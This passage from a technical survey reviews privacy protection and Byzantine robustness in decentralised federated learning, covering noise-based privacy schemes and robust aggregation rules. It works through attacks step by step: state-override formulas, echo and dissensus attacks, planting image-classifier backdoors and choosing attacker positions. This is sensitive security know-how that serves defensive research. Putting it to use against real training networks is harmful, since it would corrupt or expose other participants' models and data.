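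Cyffers and colleagues also trained the housing model with 2,000 and 4,000 participants who drew a new random graph after each gradient step. Changing neighbours this way spread the privacy loss more evenly. Accuracy was similar to that of a model trained by a trusted server averaging equally noisy updates.

The researchers themselves say that the average privacy loss is not a proper guarantee. Suppose 2,048 participants have 11 neighbours each and run 20 rounds of averaging. Each participant receives 220 messages, so the loss to a direct neighbour is 2,048/220 times the average, or about nine times.

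The figures for distant participants have a more serious problem. The formula adds up the privacy losses as if each message carried fresh noise, but Muffliato adds noise only once, before the averaging starts. An attacker who knows the weights can undo the averaging with the method that El Mrini and colleagues published two years later. On the chain, participant 5's privacy loss is then the full local amount, not half a per cent of it.

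The average holds up better, because T messages give an attacker at most T equations for n unknown noisy values. Distance still protects people who are further from the attacker than the number of averaging steps. *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Against its stronger adversaries, who may eavesdrop on messages or corrupt some participants, Muffliato has the same error as local noise.

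### Tokens on sparse graphs

Cyffers, Bellet and Upadhyay (2024), in *Differentially Private Decentralized Learning with Random Walks*, returned to the token and let it walk on any connected graph. Every holder adds fresh noise, so an observer cannot remove the protection by algebra. The bound on the loss from u to v has two parts. One is the same for every pair and matches the complete graph. The other is proportional to

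Σ_i (W^i_uv − 1/n) / i,

where W^i_uv is the probability that the token gets from u to v in i steps. The sum is large if the token tends to reach v soon after leaving u, and it can be negative for pairs that are far apart.

The researchers compared this method with Muffliato on the housing task, with 2,048 participants and four kinds of graph. They set the noise so that both methods had the same average privacy loss.

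| Average privacy loss | Accuracy with gossip | Accuracy with a token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60–70% | 80–84% |
| 1 | 66–77% | 85–90% |
| 2 | 67–89% | 92–94% |

Part of the token's advantage comes from taking many small, noisy steps, which made better progress than a few large, less noisy ones. If each participant contributes ten times, gossip takes ten steps, each using the whole group's average gradient, while the token takes more than 20,000. The token takes its steps one after another, however, so a run with many participants may take much longer.

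Muffliato's formula implies that the token leaks less than gossip to nearby participants and usually more to distant ones. Cyffers and colleagues warn that privacy levels which differ from pair to pair can create "a false sense of security". The warning also applies to their own accuracy figures, because a participant can infer little about its privacy loss to a neighbour from an average loss of 1.

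### Noise that cancels between neighbours

The methods described so far leave all the noise in the result. *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues, 2024) proposes DECOR, in which most of the noise cancels, like the masks in secure aggregation. A small part stays in the result to protect the model itself.

1. Each participant computes a gradient and clips it, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a fixed limit.
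2. For each neighbour, it draws a noise value from a random seed the two exchanged at the start. One of them adds the value and the other subtracts it.
3. It adds a much smaller noise value of its own, takes the gradient step and sends the model to its neighbours.
4. Everyone averages as usual.

On a complete graph with equal weights, the shared noise disappears in a single averaging step, but on a sparse graph some remains. Suppose four participants on a ring have shared noise of 30, −60, 45 and −15, which adds up to zero. After each averages its value with those of its two neighbours, the values are −15, 5, −10 and 20. These still add up to zero and keep shrinking with further averaging, but the participants add new noise every round. Allouah and colleagues proved that this leftover noise slows training but that its effect fades faster than the main error as training continues.

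The shared noise has to be larger on poorly connected graphs. Its variance is inversely proportional to the graph's algebraic connectivity, a measure of how hard the graph is to split. For 16 participants, the connectivity is 16 on a complete graph and 0.15 on a ring, so the ring needs about 100 times the variance. The final accuracy still matches that of central noise, up to constants, on any connected graph, whereas Muffliato achieves this only on well-connected graphs.

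The guarantee holds against an outsider who reads every message but knows none of the seeds. It also covers curious participants who don't collude, provided the graph stays connected when any one of them is removed. A chain doesn't meet this condition. The person at the end has only one neighbour, who knows the shared noise and can subtract it. Only the small private noise remains, which is about √n times too weak to protect an individual model. On a ring, two colluders can do the same to a person between them. In larger, better-connected graphs, the method can tolerate a constant share of colluders.

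In tests with 16 participants, DECOR trained a small neural network on handwritten digits to within one percentage point of the accuracy achieved with central noise, on both a ring and a grid. At the strictest privacy setting, local noise was almost ten points worse than central noise. The tests covered only the outside eavesdropper and the protection of single records rather than whole datasets, so they provide little evidence of how the method performs against curious neighbours.

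In *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise*, Rodio, Chen and Larsson (2025) fit the noise correlations to the whole graph and its mixing weights instead of to pairs of neighbours. In their experiments, this cancelled more noise and gave better models than the pairwise schemes did.

### Tighter accounting

Participants can also add less noise by calculating their privacy loss more precisely, since they add more than they need when the proven limit is above the true loss. *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) improves the calculation for a token on a graph in two ways. It uses the probability that the token first reaches v at a given step, while the 2024 analysis used the probability that the token is at v at that step, whether or not it had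 been there before. It also replaces Rényi differential privacy with f-differential privacy, which keeps the whole curve of an attacker's best trade-off between false alarms and missed detections, so less information is lost when the losses from many steps are combined.

The algorithm stays the same but needs less noise for the same ε. With 256 participants holding 64 images each, accuracy on handwritten digits changed as follows.

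| Graph | ε | Earlier accounting | With first arrivals | With f-differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 86.7% | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| Complete | 5 | 81.3% | 85.2% | 86.9% |
| Expander | 10 | 79.7% | 82.3% | 85.4% |
| Expander | 5 | 64.7% | 70.6% | 79.2% |

The largest gain, 14.5 points, is on the sparse graph at the stricter setting. Even at that setting, ε = 5, an attacker could in principle become 99.3% sure. The researchers also set the noise by the privacy loss from one participant to one other, not by the worst pair in the network. Under the same accounting, DECOR was also more accurate at equal ε on a ring and a torus of 16 participants.

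### Participants who disconnect

If two participants add noise that cancels out between them, it no longer cancels when one goes offline, as with the masks in secure aggregation. INCA, the protocol in *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms*, avoids this by having each participant cancel its own noise. Participants feed their values into the averaging in equal portions, adding new noise at each step and removing the noise from the previous step.

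Suppose a participant holds the number 12 and splits it into three portions of 4, adding noise values of 30 and −50 and cancelling each at the next step. It contributes 4 + 30 = 34, then 4 − 30 − 50 = −76, and finally 4 + 50 = 54, which add up to 12. Participants also add a small noise value that never cancels, which protects the published average. If a participant disconnects halfway, the error is limited to its missing portions, the latest noise value and the contents of the message it failed to pass on.

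For 1,024 participants holding numbers between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1 and no dropouts, the formulas give a typical error in the average of 0.047 with central noise and 1.5 with local noise. The local average is useless because its error is larger than the range of the numbers. INCA matches central noise if everyone is honest, and its error rises only to 0.086 if an adversary has corrupted 70% of the participants.

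The researchers also simulated 200 participants, of whom 10% were corrupt and 5%, 10% or 20% dropped out. INCA had a smaller error than two earlier protocols that use pairwise noise. One of these came close only when a single participant dropped out during its repair round. INCA also needs little communication, since about 15 messages per participant were enough in simulations of 5,000 participants without dropouts.

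However, it computes averages, and the researchers did not test it on training a model, where the same data would be used in hundreds of averages. It also depends on people changing their neighbours, as described earlier.

### Hiding who sent a message

Some of the token results need the sender to stay anonymous. People have long assumed that gossip provides this by itself, because it seems hard to tell who started a rumour that spreads through random contacts. Bellet, Guerraoui and Hendrikx (2019) tested this assumption in *Who started this rumor?*, using differential privacy with the source's identity as the secret. They considered a complete graph in which f of the n participants are curious.

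In the standard protocol, every participant who knows the rumour keeps passing it on. On large graphs this does not hide the source, because the source has been spreading the rumour the longest and is likely to reach a curious participant first. If participants pass the rumour on only once each time they hear it, the privacy is as good as any gossip protocol can offer, but spreading it to all n participants takes about n log n messages, sent one after another. If participants instead stop with a high probability after each message, the rumour spreads much faster and most of the privacy remains.

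Guerraoui, Kermarrec and colleagues (2023), in *On the Inherent Anonymity of Gossiping*, proved that no gossip protocol can meaningfully guarantee the source's anonymity on a poorly connected graph. Well-connected graphs can protect the source both from curious participants in random positions and from those who know the graph and choose their positions, although faster spreading always weakens the protection. In decentralised learning, a token's path therefore needs its own protection, such as anonymous routing, and participants who can choose their neighbours are more dangerous than those placed at random.

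### The same noise with a server

Pasquini and colleagues object that a server can use the same noise with less loss of accuracy. With secure aggregation, each of n participants adds noise √n times weaker than local noise, and the server can recover only the total. That total carries as much noise as a trusted party would have added, so the group gets the accuracy of central differential privacy without trusting the server with anyone's update. Allouah and colleagues accept that such methods reach the central optimum, but say they either don't work with peer-to-peer messages alone or require a lot of communication and computation.

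Amplification by decentralisation therefore improves on local noise, but even the best decentralised methods only match central noise. Participants who already have a server with secure aggregation would not need less noise if they removed it. Those who cannot agree on a server can avoid some of the accuracy loss from local noise, as long as everyone follows the protocol. That condition matters because noise also makes malicious updates harder to filter out.

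Collusion also does less damage with a server. If 100 of 10,000 participants share their noise values with the server's operator, the noise that protects the others becomes only 0.5% weaker. On a ring with correlated noise, a participant's two neighbours can remove almost all of its protection by colluding.

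## What a malicious participant can do to other people's models

Most of the attacks described so far come from participants who follow the protocol and only try to learn from what they receive. A Byzantine participant can send anything, and removing the server gives it more freedom. A federated server receives every update, so it can compare them and discard suspicious ones. It can also decide who may join, and it normally sends everyone the same model. In decentralised learning, participants see only their neighbours' updates and must judge them without a server's help. Nobody checks whether two neighbours are the same person, and a malicious participant can send each neighbour a different message in the same round.

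### How far one sender can move an average

Pasquini and colleagues start by noting that when a participant averages m updates with equal weights, including its own, each update makes up 1/m of the result. A sender that can shift its update by at most 1 can therefore shift the result by at most 1/m. In federated learning, m is the number of participants, so with 36 participants the limit is 1/36. On a torus of 36 participants, each one averages only five updates, so a malicious neighbour can shift the result by up to 1/5. The limit is 1/3 on a ring and 1/2 for a participant with only one neighbour.

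These figures make sparse graphs look worse for the group than they are. If the mixing matrix is symmetric, the weights that participants give to any one sender add up to 1, whatever the graph. On the torus, a malicious participant has a weight of 1/5 in its own model and in each of its four neighbours' models. With a server, it has a weight of 1/36 in all 36 models. A sparse graph therefore concentrates one participant's influence on a few others, who then pass it on in weaker form. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) notes that a malicious update reaches the whole network in one round if a server fails to filter it out.

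*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) argues that the danger on a graph depends on the total weight honest participants give to malicious neighbours, rather than on the number of attackers. One attacker on a ring of ten is 10% of the network, but its two neighbours each give it a third of the weight in their averages. Many attackers with low weights may do less harm than one attacker with high weights and links to everyone.

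### Overriding a neighbour's model

The limit of 1/m disappears if an attacker can send numbers of any size. Pasquini and colleagues exploit this in the state-override attack. Suppose the victim has a value of 2 for one parameter, its honest neighbour has 4, and the attacker wants the victim to end up with 10. The victim averages three updates, so they have to add up to 30. The attacker sends 30 − 2 − 4 = 24, and the average is 10. In general, to plant a model w* the attacker sends

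m · w* − (the sum of the other m − 1 updates, including the victim's own).

This gives the attacker full control however many neighbours the victim has, but the attacker must be linked to all of them to know which updates to cancel, and it must send its message last. If everyone must send at the same time, the attacker can use the previous round's updates instead. If these were 2.3 and 4.2, it would send 23.5, and the victim would end up with 9.83. When Pasquini and colleagues tested this version, the attacker controlled at least 98.7% of the victim's model, and almost 100% by the end of training.

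An attacker without a link to one of the victim's neighbours can guess that neighbour's update. If it guesses 3 instead of 4, it sends 25, and the victim gets 10.33, which is close enough to the target to ruin the model. A malicious federated client could do something similar by using the last global model as its guess for everybody else's update. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, mention that a client that magnifies its update enough could overwrite the global model. But a federated client changes the same model for everyone, and the server can detect that one update is far larger than the rest. A decentralised attacker can choose a different model for each victim, who has only a few other updates for comparison.

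### From manipulation to reconstruction

The state-override attack is also a privacy attack. A passive attacker needs to find out which parameters the victim started from before it can calculate the gradient. An active attacker can choose them:

1. It overrides the victim's model with parameters designed to make the gradient retain as much as possible about the training examples.
2. The victim trains on its own data and sends out the result.
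3. The attacker knows the planted parameters, so it can calculate the gradient from this result and run gradient inversion on it.

Pasquini and colleagues used this method to reconstruct photographs from a batch of 64, whereas their passive attack used batches of 16. The attack takes two rounds, one to plant the model and one to collect the result. An attacker with enough links can run it on several neighbours at once by sending each a different message.

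Here the accuracy of the override matters more. If the victim ends up with 10.33 instead of 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, the calculated gradient is off by 3.3, because dividing by the learning rate multiplies the error by ten. Secure aggregation hides the updates that the attacker has to cancel, so the exact attack is impossible unless the attacker can separate the sums.

### Taking over a whole network

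When an attacker overrides its neighbours' models, those neighbours pass the planted model on. *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, 2023) tests how far the planted model spreads among eight honest participants and one attacker. The participants trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, and each held different digits. The honest participants limited how far a neighbour could pull their model in one round, a defence called clipping. The attacker tried to set every parameter to zero.

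By the middle of training, every participant had the attacker's model. Final accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Without the attack, it was 84% to 87% on a torus network and 63% to 81% on a dumbbell network (two tightly connected groups joined by a narrow bridge). With clipping, the attack still worked but took more rounds.

This is a severe result, but the conditions favoured the attacker. It knew every message on the network, and on a torus of nine participants it was a neighbour of four of the eight honest ones. The experiment shows that a single member can take over a small group. It is weaker evidence of what one attacker could do among hundreds of participants, most of whom are many steps away.

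### Echoing a neighbour's data

An attacker can also make a neighbour's model leak more without choosing its parameters. In Pasquini and colleagues' echo attack, the attacker sends the victim's contribution back to it. The attacker isolates this contribution by subtracting the other neighbours' models, as in the passive attack, and sends the result to all its neighbours. The victim receives it directly, and again later in weaker form through any neighbours it shares with the attacker.

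In the earlier example on a torus, one parameter was 10 in the victim's model and averaged 8 in the others, and subtraction gave 18. If the victim's three honest neighbours and the attacker all send 8, the victim's new value is 8.4. If the attacker sends 18 instead, the new value is 10.4. Averaging should have pulled the victim towards the group, but the echo cancels this pull and the victim keeps overfitting to its own data.

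In the main text, Pasquini and colleagues report a fourfold increase in generalisation error, apparently compared with training without the attack. In the appendix, they compare participants during the same attack, with 36 participants connected in a torus and training on CIFAR-100 photographs. The victim's generalisation error was on average about ten times that of participants who were not targeted. This made membership inference more accurate, even after the models had converged, because the echoes had skewed the shared model towards the victim's data.

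The attacker needs no training data and does almost no computation. The attack was most effective against victims with few neighbours, as the 1/m limit predicts. A federated client can't carry out this attack because it receives only the global model and has no individual contribution to send back. Clipping doesn't solve the problem because, like an echo, it makes participants rely more on their own models.

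### Keeping honest models apart

Attackers can also prevent the others from agreeing. He and colleagues call this a dissensus attack. Suppose two honest participants have the values 2 and 4, and both have a link to the attacker and to each other. If everyone were honest, averaging would give them the same value. Instead, the attacker sends 0 to the first and 6 to the second:

- (2 + 4 + 0) / 3 = 2
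- (2 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 4

Neither value changes, as if the two had never communicated. The attacker can also exaggerate its messages. If it sends −1 and 7, the values become 1.67 and 4.33, further apart than before. The general formula for the message to participant i is

x_i − ε · Σ_k W_ik (x_k − x_i) / (total weight i gives to attackers),

where the sum covers i's honest neighbours. At ε = 1, the attack exactly cancels what i would have learned from them, and at higher values it pushes i away from them. A small ε is harder to detect because the message stays close to i's own model.

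The attack can prevent agreement even on a complete graph. The three people above form one, and their models stay apart because each honest participant receives only one of the two distortions, −2 or +2. He and colleagues state that the attack can't prevent agreement on a complete graph because its distortions add up to zero, but they cancel only if somebody adds them together, as a server would. Participants who are all linked to one another can stop an attacker from sending them different distortions by using a broadcast protocol, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message. Such protocols are not available on a sparse graph.

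He and colleagues trained models with 11 honest participants, who used clipping, on a variant of the dumbbell graph. They added up to three attackers and set ε to 1.5. Accuracy fell as the attackers' weight increased. At high weights, averaging all the honest models gave a worse model than averaging those within either of the graph's two groups, which suggests that the groups had converged to different solutions.

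An attacker can also single out one person. In Raynal and colleagues' sandtrap attack, the attacker cancels everything the victim receives from its neighbours, and sends the others the average of the honest updates without the victim's. On the torus of nine, the victim's accuracy fell to between 9% and 15%, because it had learned little beyond its own digits. The others reached only 49% to 62%, compared with 84% to 87% without an attack. A federated client cannot isolate someone like this, because the server sends everyone the same average.

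### Backdoors

All these attacks leave signs, such as poor accuracy or models that don't agree. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally on ordinary inputs and gives the attacker's chosen answer only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture. To create a backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some of its training pictures, labels them with the chosen answer and trains as usual.

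Syros and colleagues tested this with 60 participants, each holding 5,200 images of handwritten digits. Three of the participants, or 5%, were malicious. They poisoned half of their images and multiplied their updates by ten. The researchers compared three kinds of graph:

- random graphs, with 5.5 neighbours per participant on average;
- small-world graphs, with 12 neighbours on average and short paths between participants;
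- scale-free graphs, with 19 neighbours on average and a few very well-connected hubs.

On all three, the attackers' trigger worked on about 99% of the test images within 200 rounds, while accuracy on clean images was at least 95% and eventually reached 97% on the small-world graph. Scale-free graphs were the most vulnerable because an attacker can choose the hubs. An attacker who could see only 20% of the network had 98% success, compared with 99% for one who could see all of it. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with 30 participants and three attackers, poisoning only 0.5% of the attackers' data gave nearly 100% success.

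Two standard defences did poorly. Discarding the highest and lowest value for each parameter before averaging did not reduce the success rate. Limiting the size of all updates to 0.25 reduced it to 40% but also greatly reduced accuracy, and looser limits barely helped. Syros and colleagues then used two limits, one of 0.1 for neighbours' updates and one of 1 for the participant's own. Even with 10% of participants malicious, the attack's success rate fell to zero after 200 rounds and accuracy was 96%. On CIFAR-10, the defence contained the attack but reduced accuracy more, and participants had to wait about 50 rounds before limiting updates so that their models could first reach a common starting point. The researchers did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

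### Where the attackers sit

In their main experiment, Syros and colleagues found that choosing well-connected attackers rather than random ones roughly doubled the attack's success rate early in training but made little difference once the model had converged. Gabrielli and Tolomei found a larger effect using weaker attacks and shorter runs.

One method scores a set of attackers by the total weight its messages have in honest participants' models after one averaging step, two steps, and so on up to the length of training. In the chain of five with symmetric weights, an attacker at the end has an average score of 0.19 after two steps, and one in the middle has 0.33. A search then looks for the set with the highest score. The attacker must know the whole graph to do this, but doesn't need any test runs. The table shows how often the backdoor worked with 50 participants, five of them malicious,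 after 30 rounds of training on handwritten digits. Participants had four to five neighbours on average.

| Graph | Random positions | Chosen positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tight groups arranged in a ring | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| Links between nearby points on a map | 32.3% | 48.9% |
| Five loosely connected communities | 27.2% | 64.7% |
| Scale-free, with hubs | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Core of ten and a sparse periphery | 17.0% | 60.6% |

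An attacker's position matters most on uneven graphs, where a randomly chosen attacker usually has few connections. These attackers did not magnify their updates, which may partly explain why position mattered more than Syros and colleagues found.

The result also casts doubt on earlier tests of defences. In BALANCE, a published defence, participants ignore models that differ too much from their own. On a random graph of 20 participants, four of them malicious, the backdoor worked 39.2% of the time with the attackers in the positions used in the original evaluation. When Gabrielli and Tolomei moved them to better positions, it worked 99.8% of the time. On a ring, the rate rose from 16.0% to 82.4%.

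A server can make some backdoors more effective. In a distributed backdoor, each attacker trains on a different piece of the trigger, and the server combines the pieces when it averages the updates. According to *DBA-DFL* (2025), this attack is much less effective without a server unless the attackers are spread evenly across the graph.

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), a benchmark that runs the same attacks with and without a server, found that federated learning has better defences against backdoors than decentralised learning. With a server, three of the defences kept the backdoor's success rate between 16% and 21%, while others let it rise as high as 84%. Without a server, both adapted federated defences and those designed for decentralised learning failed when 15% of participants were malicious, especially if participants had very different data. The benchmark reports the success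 rate for the worst-affected honest participant. This test is stricter when every participant has a different model than when they all share one, but it is the right measure for someone who wants to know whether they can trust their own model.

### Fake identities

The percentages above assume that each attacker counts as one participant. In a Sybil attack, one person joins under many names. If a participant on a torus accepts five fake neighbours in addition to its four real ones, the attacker has half the weight in its average, even if every update is small. Syros and colleagues note that researchers have shown such attacks to be feasible in many peer-to-peer systems and that they are very difficult to prevent. One defence, from *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach, 2023), looks for suspiciously similar updates. It was the only method tested with consistent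 accuracy across all the attack scenarios, but it relies on the fake identities behaving alike. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) instead ties trust to computing work. Newcomers start with an empty public record, and existing members check their calculations before accepting them. One missing or invalid result leads to a ban. An attacker can still divide its computers among any number of names, but this adds little to its influence unless it also does more work.

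An attacker can also invent participants, and a proof by He and colleagues shows that no averaging rule can always cope with this. Suppose a single link connects two equal-sized groups, A and B, and the attacker has one link to each. Everyone in A holds the value 0. In the first scenario, everyone in B also holds 0, but the attacker pretends to be the gateway to another group whose members all hold 1. In the second, everyone in B holds 1 and the attacker's invented group holds 0. In both scenarios, A appears to have one neighbouring group with 0 and one with 1. The true average is 0 in the first scenario and 0.5 in the second, so whatever average A settles on is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. The attacker needs only two links, however large the groups are. Extra links between the real groups make this deception harder, so He and colleagues recommend adding some at random.

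### A malicious server

A malicious server can send every participant any model it likes in every round, without knowing the others' updates or waiting to send last. A malicious participant can fully control another participant only if it can also observe that participant's neighbours. On a fixed six-by-six torus, a single participant with four links cannot fully control anyone, although it can still guess, echo or plant a backdoor.

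Raynal and colleagues conclude that decentralised learning is always less robust than federated learning, but they compare only malicious participants in the two systems, so they assume that the server is honest. The evidence supports their conclusion for a group that has an honest server, since the server gives everyone the same model and can compare all the updates. If a group doesn't trust the server's operator, removing the server prevents the operator from controlling everyone's models, but it lets many participants each control the models of a few others.

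That advantage lasts only while the graph limits who can connect to whom. An attacker linked to every participant can set every model in every round, as a malicious server could. Pasquini and colleagues point out that restricting links is difficult without a coordinator who knows the whole graph, and that a malicious coordinator could arrange the graph in its own favour. Participants can instead accept links only from people they already trust, but this rules out open networks that anyone can join.

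## Aggregation rules that limit malicious participants

A plain average gives every number its full weight, however extreme, so a state-override attack can replace a neighbour's model with a single message. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule whose result a few bad updates cannot change much. Researchers developed most of these rules for federated learning, where a server applies them once per round to all participants' updates. In decentralised learning, each participant applies them only to the few updates it receives from its neighbours, which weakens the protection.

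### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose a participant has five values for one parameter, including its own. Four are honest (2, 3, 4 and 7, which average 4), and the fifth comes from an attacker. Three common aggregation rules work as follows.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately.
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where f is the number of attackers it has to withstand. Here f is 1.
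- Krum, which dates from 2017, compares whole models. For each of the n models, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 closest others (two in this example), and it keeps the single model with the smallest total.

| Rule | Attacker sends 96 | Attacker sends 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 22.4 | 3.58 |
| Median | 4 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.67 | 3 |
| Krum | 3 | 2 |

Sending 96 badly distorts the plain average but hardly affects the other rules. An attacker who knows about the defence does better by sending 1.9, which looks like an ordinary value. All three rules then end up further from 4 than the plain average does, because they ignore the honest 7. The rules therefore limit the damage from extreme values but can be less accurate than the plain average under milder attacks.

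### A measure of robustness

*Fixing by Mixing* is the source of the usual way to compare such rules, called (f, κ)-robustness. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) measures the error against the spread of the honest updates. A rule R is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any group U of n − f of them,

‖R(v_1, …, v_n) − v̄_U‖² ≤ κ · (1/|U|) Σ_{i in U} ‖v_i − v̄_U‖²,

where v̄_U is the group's average. The squared error is therefore at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. The condition covers every possible group because the rule has no way of knowing which n − f updates are honest. In the example, the honest variance is 3.5. When the attacker sends 1.9, the squared error is 1 for the median, or 0.29 times the variance, and 4 for Krum, or 1.14 times the variance.

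No rule can make κ arbitrarily small. Suppose four of the five values are 0 and one is 1. The four zeros may be the honest values, with a variance of zero, so the rule has to return 0. But the attacker may instead have sent one of the zeros. The honest values are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. Returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625, which is a third of that variance, so κ must be at least 1/3. For n updates, the same argument gives a minimum of f/(n − 2f), which grows without limit as the attackers approach half of the group.

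Krum, the median and similar rules can fall well short of this minimum. *Fixing by Mixing* improves them by adding a first step called nearest neighbour mixing. This step replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the example with 1.9, Krum then returns 2.73 instead of 2. Mixing improves the worst case but not every case, and here it makes the median slightly worse, moving it from 3 to 2.73.

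### Judging from a few neighbours

Each participant receives updates from only a few others, and such a small sample can contain a far larger share of attackers than the whole network does. Suppose 20% of a large network is malicious and everyone has five random neighbours. The chance of having exactly three malicious neighbours is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.1%, and the chance of having four or five is another 0.7%, so about 5.8% of honest participants have a malicious majority among their neighbours. With fifteen neighbours, the figure drops to about 0.4%.

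Among 1,000 honest participants, that means 58 people if everyone has five neighbours, or four if everyone has fifteen. None of the rules above protects them. On a fixed graph, they keep the same neighbours for the whole run and continue to pass their models on to others. Attackers who choose their positions can surround more people than they would by chance.

Robust rules can also fail on a graph with no attackers. He and colleagues trained digit recognition on a dumbbell graph, where one group held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9. They tested the trimmed mean, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) and MOZI, which keeps only neighbours whose models are close to the participant's own and do well on its data. All three reached only about 50% accuracy. Each group could learn about the other's digits only through the single link between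 them, and the rules discarded the updates sent over that link as outliers.

Bucketing, which averages the updates in random batches before applying the rule, raised the trimmed mean above 50% but barely helped the geometric median and MOZI. All three passed 50% only with both bucketing and a second link between the groups.

### Clipping around one's own model

He and colleagues designed ClippedGossip to keep such links useful. Participants take their own model as the reference point and limit how far each neighbour can pull them away from it:

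x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij · (x_i + clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i)), with clip(z, τ) = min(1, τ/‖z‖) · z.

Here x_i and x_j are the models after local training. Clipping shortens any difference longer than the clipping radius τ to length τ, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter differences unchanged.

In the earlier state-override example, the victim has the value 2, its honest neighbour has 4, the attacker sends 24, and each has a weight of 1/3. The plain average is 10. With a clipping radius of 1, the differences from the victim's value shrink from 2 and 22 to 1, and the average becomes (2 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 2.67. The attacker can now move the victim by at most 1/3 per round, but clipping also halves the honest neighbour's influence. If the attacker sends −20 instead, the two clipped differences cancel and the victim stays at 2.

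A radius of 2 would leave the honest neighbour alone and give 3.33. This is the radius that the theory recommends:

τ_i² = (1/δ_i) · Σ_{honest j} W_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖²,

where δ_i is the total weight that participant i gives to attackers. In the example, this is 3 × (1/3) × 2² = 4, so τ is 2. The trouble is that calculating it requires knowing which neighbours are honest, and anyone who knows that has no need for clipping. In practice, He and colleagues set the radius from the distances to a participant's closest neighbours. This worked well in their experiments, but their proof doesn't cover it.

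The experiments tested the practical version of ClippedGossip with two attackers on a small-world graph of ten honest participants and on a torus of nine, with uneven data and four kinds of attack. The attackers could collude and knew everything about the training. ClippedGossip gave the best results throughout, followed by the geometric median. However, the method assumes that all messages arrive on time.

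### Attacker weight and connectivity

The guarantee for ClippedGossip depends on two quantities. One is δ_max, the largest total weight that any honest participant gives to attackers. The other is γ, the spectral gap of the graph that remains after removing the attackers. With the theoretical radius, one round multiplies the honest participants' typical distance from their average by at most

1 − γ + c√δ_max,

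where c is a constant. Averaging reduces the distance and the attackers increase it, so the honest participants are sure to get closer only if γ is larger than c√δ_max. The tolerated attacker weight is therefore of order γ², and halving the spectral gap cuts it to a quarter.

This condition is hard to meet on sparse graphs. The earlier ring of 150 participants has a spectral gap of about 0.0006, whose square is less than one in a million, while a single attacker on that ring has a third of the weight in each neighbour's average. He and colleagues give a gap of 0.35 with attackers at 10% as an example of a case the guarantee covers.

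Attackers cannot easily raise their weight by lying about how many neighbours they have. Metropolis weights, a common scheme, give the link between participants i and j a weight of 1/(1 + max(d_i, d_j)), where d_i and d_j are their numbers of neighbours. An attacker that reports too few neighbours still gets no more than 1/(1 + d_i) from participant i.

The honest participants also have to stay connected to one another. If removing the attackers splits them into separate groups, γ is zero, and anything the groups exchange passes through an attacker. One attacker in the middle of a chain is enough to split them, as are two non-adjacent attackers on a ring. Earlier methods based on the trimmed mean required the honest graph to stay connected even after losing as many additional links as there were attackers.

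### When one third is the limit

An older result in distributed computing shows that a group can't reliably agree on anything once a third or more of its members are Byzantine. Whether this limit applies to training depends mainly on how messages travel. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) studies a group in which everyone can reach everyone, members may hold different data, and attackers can delay any message for any finite time.

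With n participants and f attackers, nobody can wait for more than n − f messages, because the attackers may never send theirs. The missing messages may instead come from slow honest participants, so up to f of the messages that arrive may be malicious. Honest messages are certain to outnumber malicious ones only if n − 2f > f, which gives the limit n > 3f. With ten participants and three attackers, at least four of the seven messages received are honest. With nine participants, as few as three of the six may be honest, which is not a majority.

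If messages arrive on time, participants can wait for everybody. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that any honest majority (n ≥ 2f + 1) is then enough for one of their methods, which relies on a broadcast protocol. They also show that their limits for delayed messages apply even with a trusted server, so the one-third limit isn't caused by removing the server.

To find these limits, they reduced training to a simpler problem that they call averaging agreement. Participants start with different vectors and have to finish with nearly equal ones. The average of the final vectors may differ from the honest starting average by at most C times the largest difference between honest starting vectors. The researchers proved that any solution with a given C yields a training method with essentially the same C, and the reverse, so limits on averaging are also limits on learning. They offer two solutions:

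- Minimum-diameter averaging finds the group of updates that lie closest together, leaving out f, and averages them. It is nearly as accurate as possible when attackers are few, but needs n ≥ 6f + 1 and a computing time that grows exponentially with the number of updates when attackers are a fixed share.
- Reliable broadcast with a trimmed mean tolerates as many attackers as any method can, n ≥ 3f + 1, but its guaranteed error is larger and it sends many more messages.

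In tests with ten computers, minimum-diameter averaging slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 when participants had similar data, and by a factor of almost three when their data differed. The broadcast version was more than ten times slower than plain averaging. That could be acceptable for ten institutions with fast connections, but both methods need every participant to communicate with every other. They also assume that participants can verify who sent a message, which rules out fake identities.

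### Breakdown points on sparse graphs

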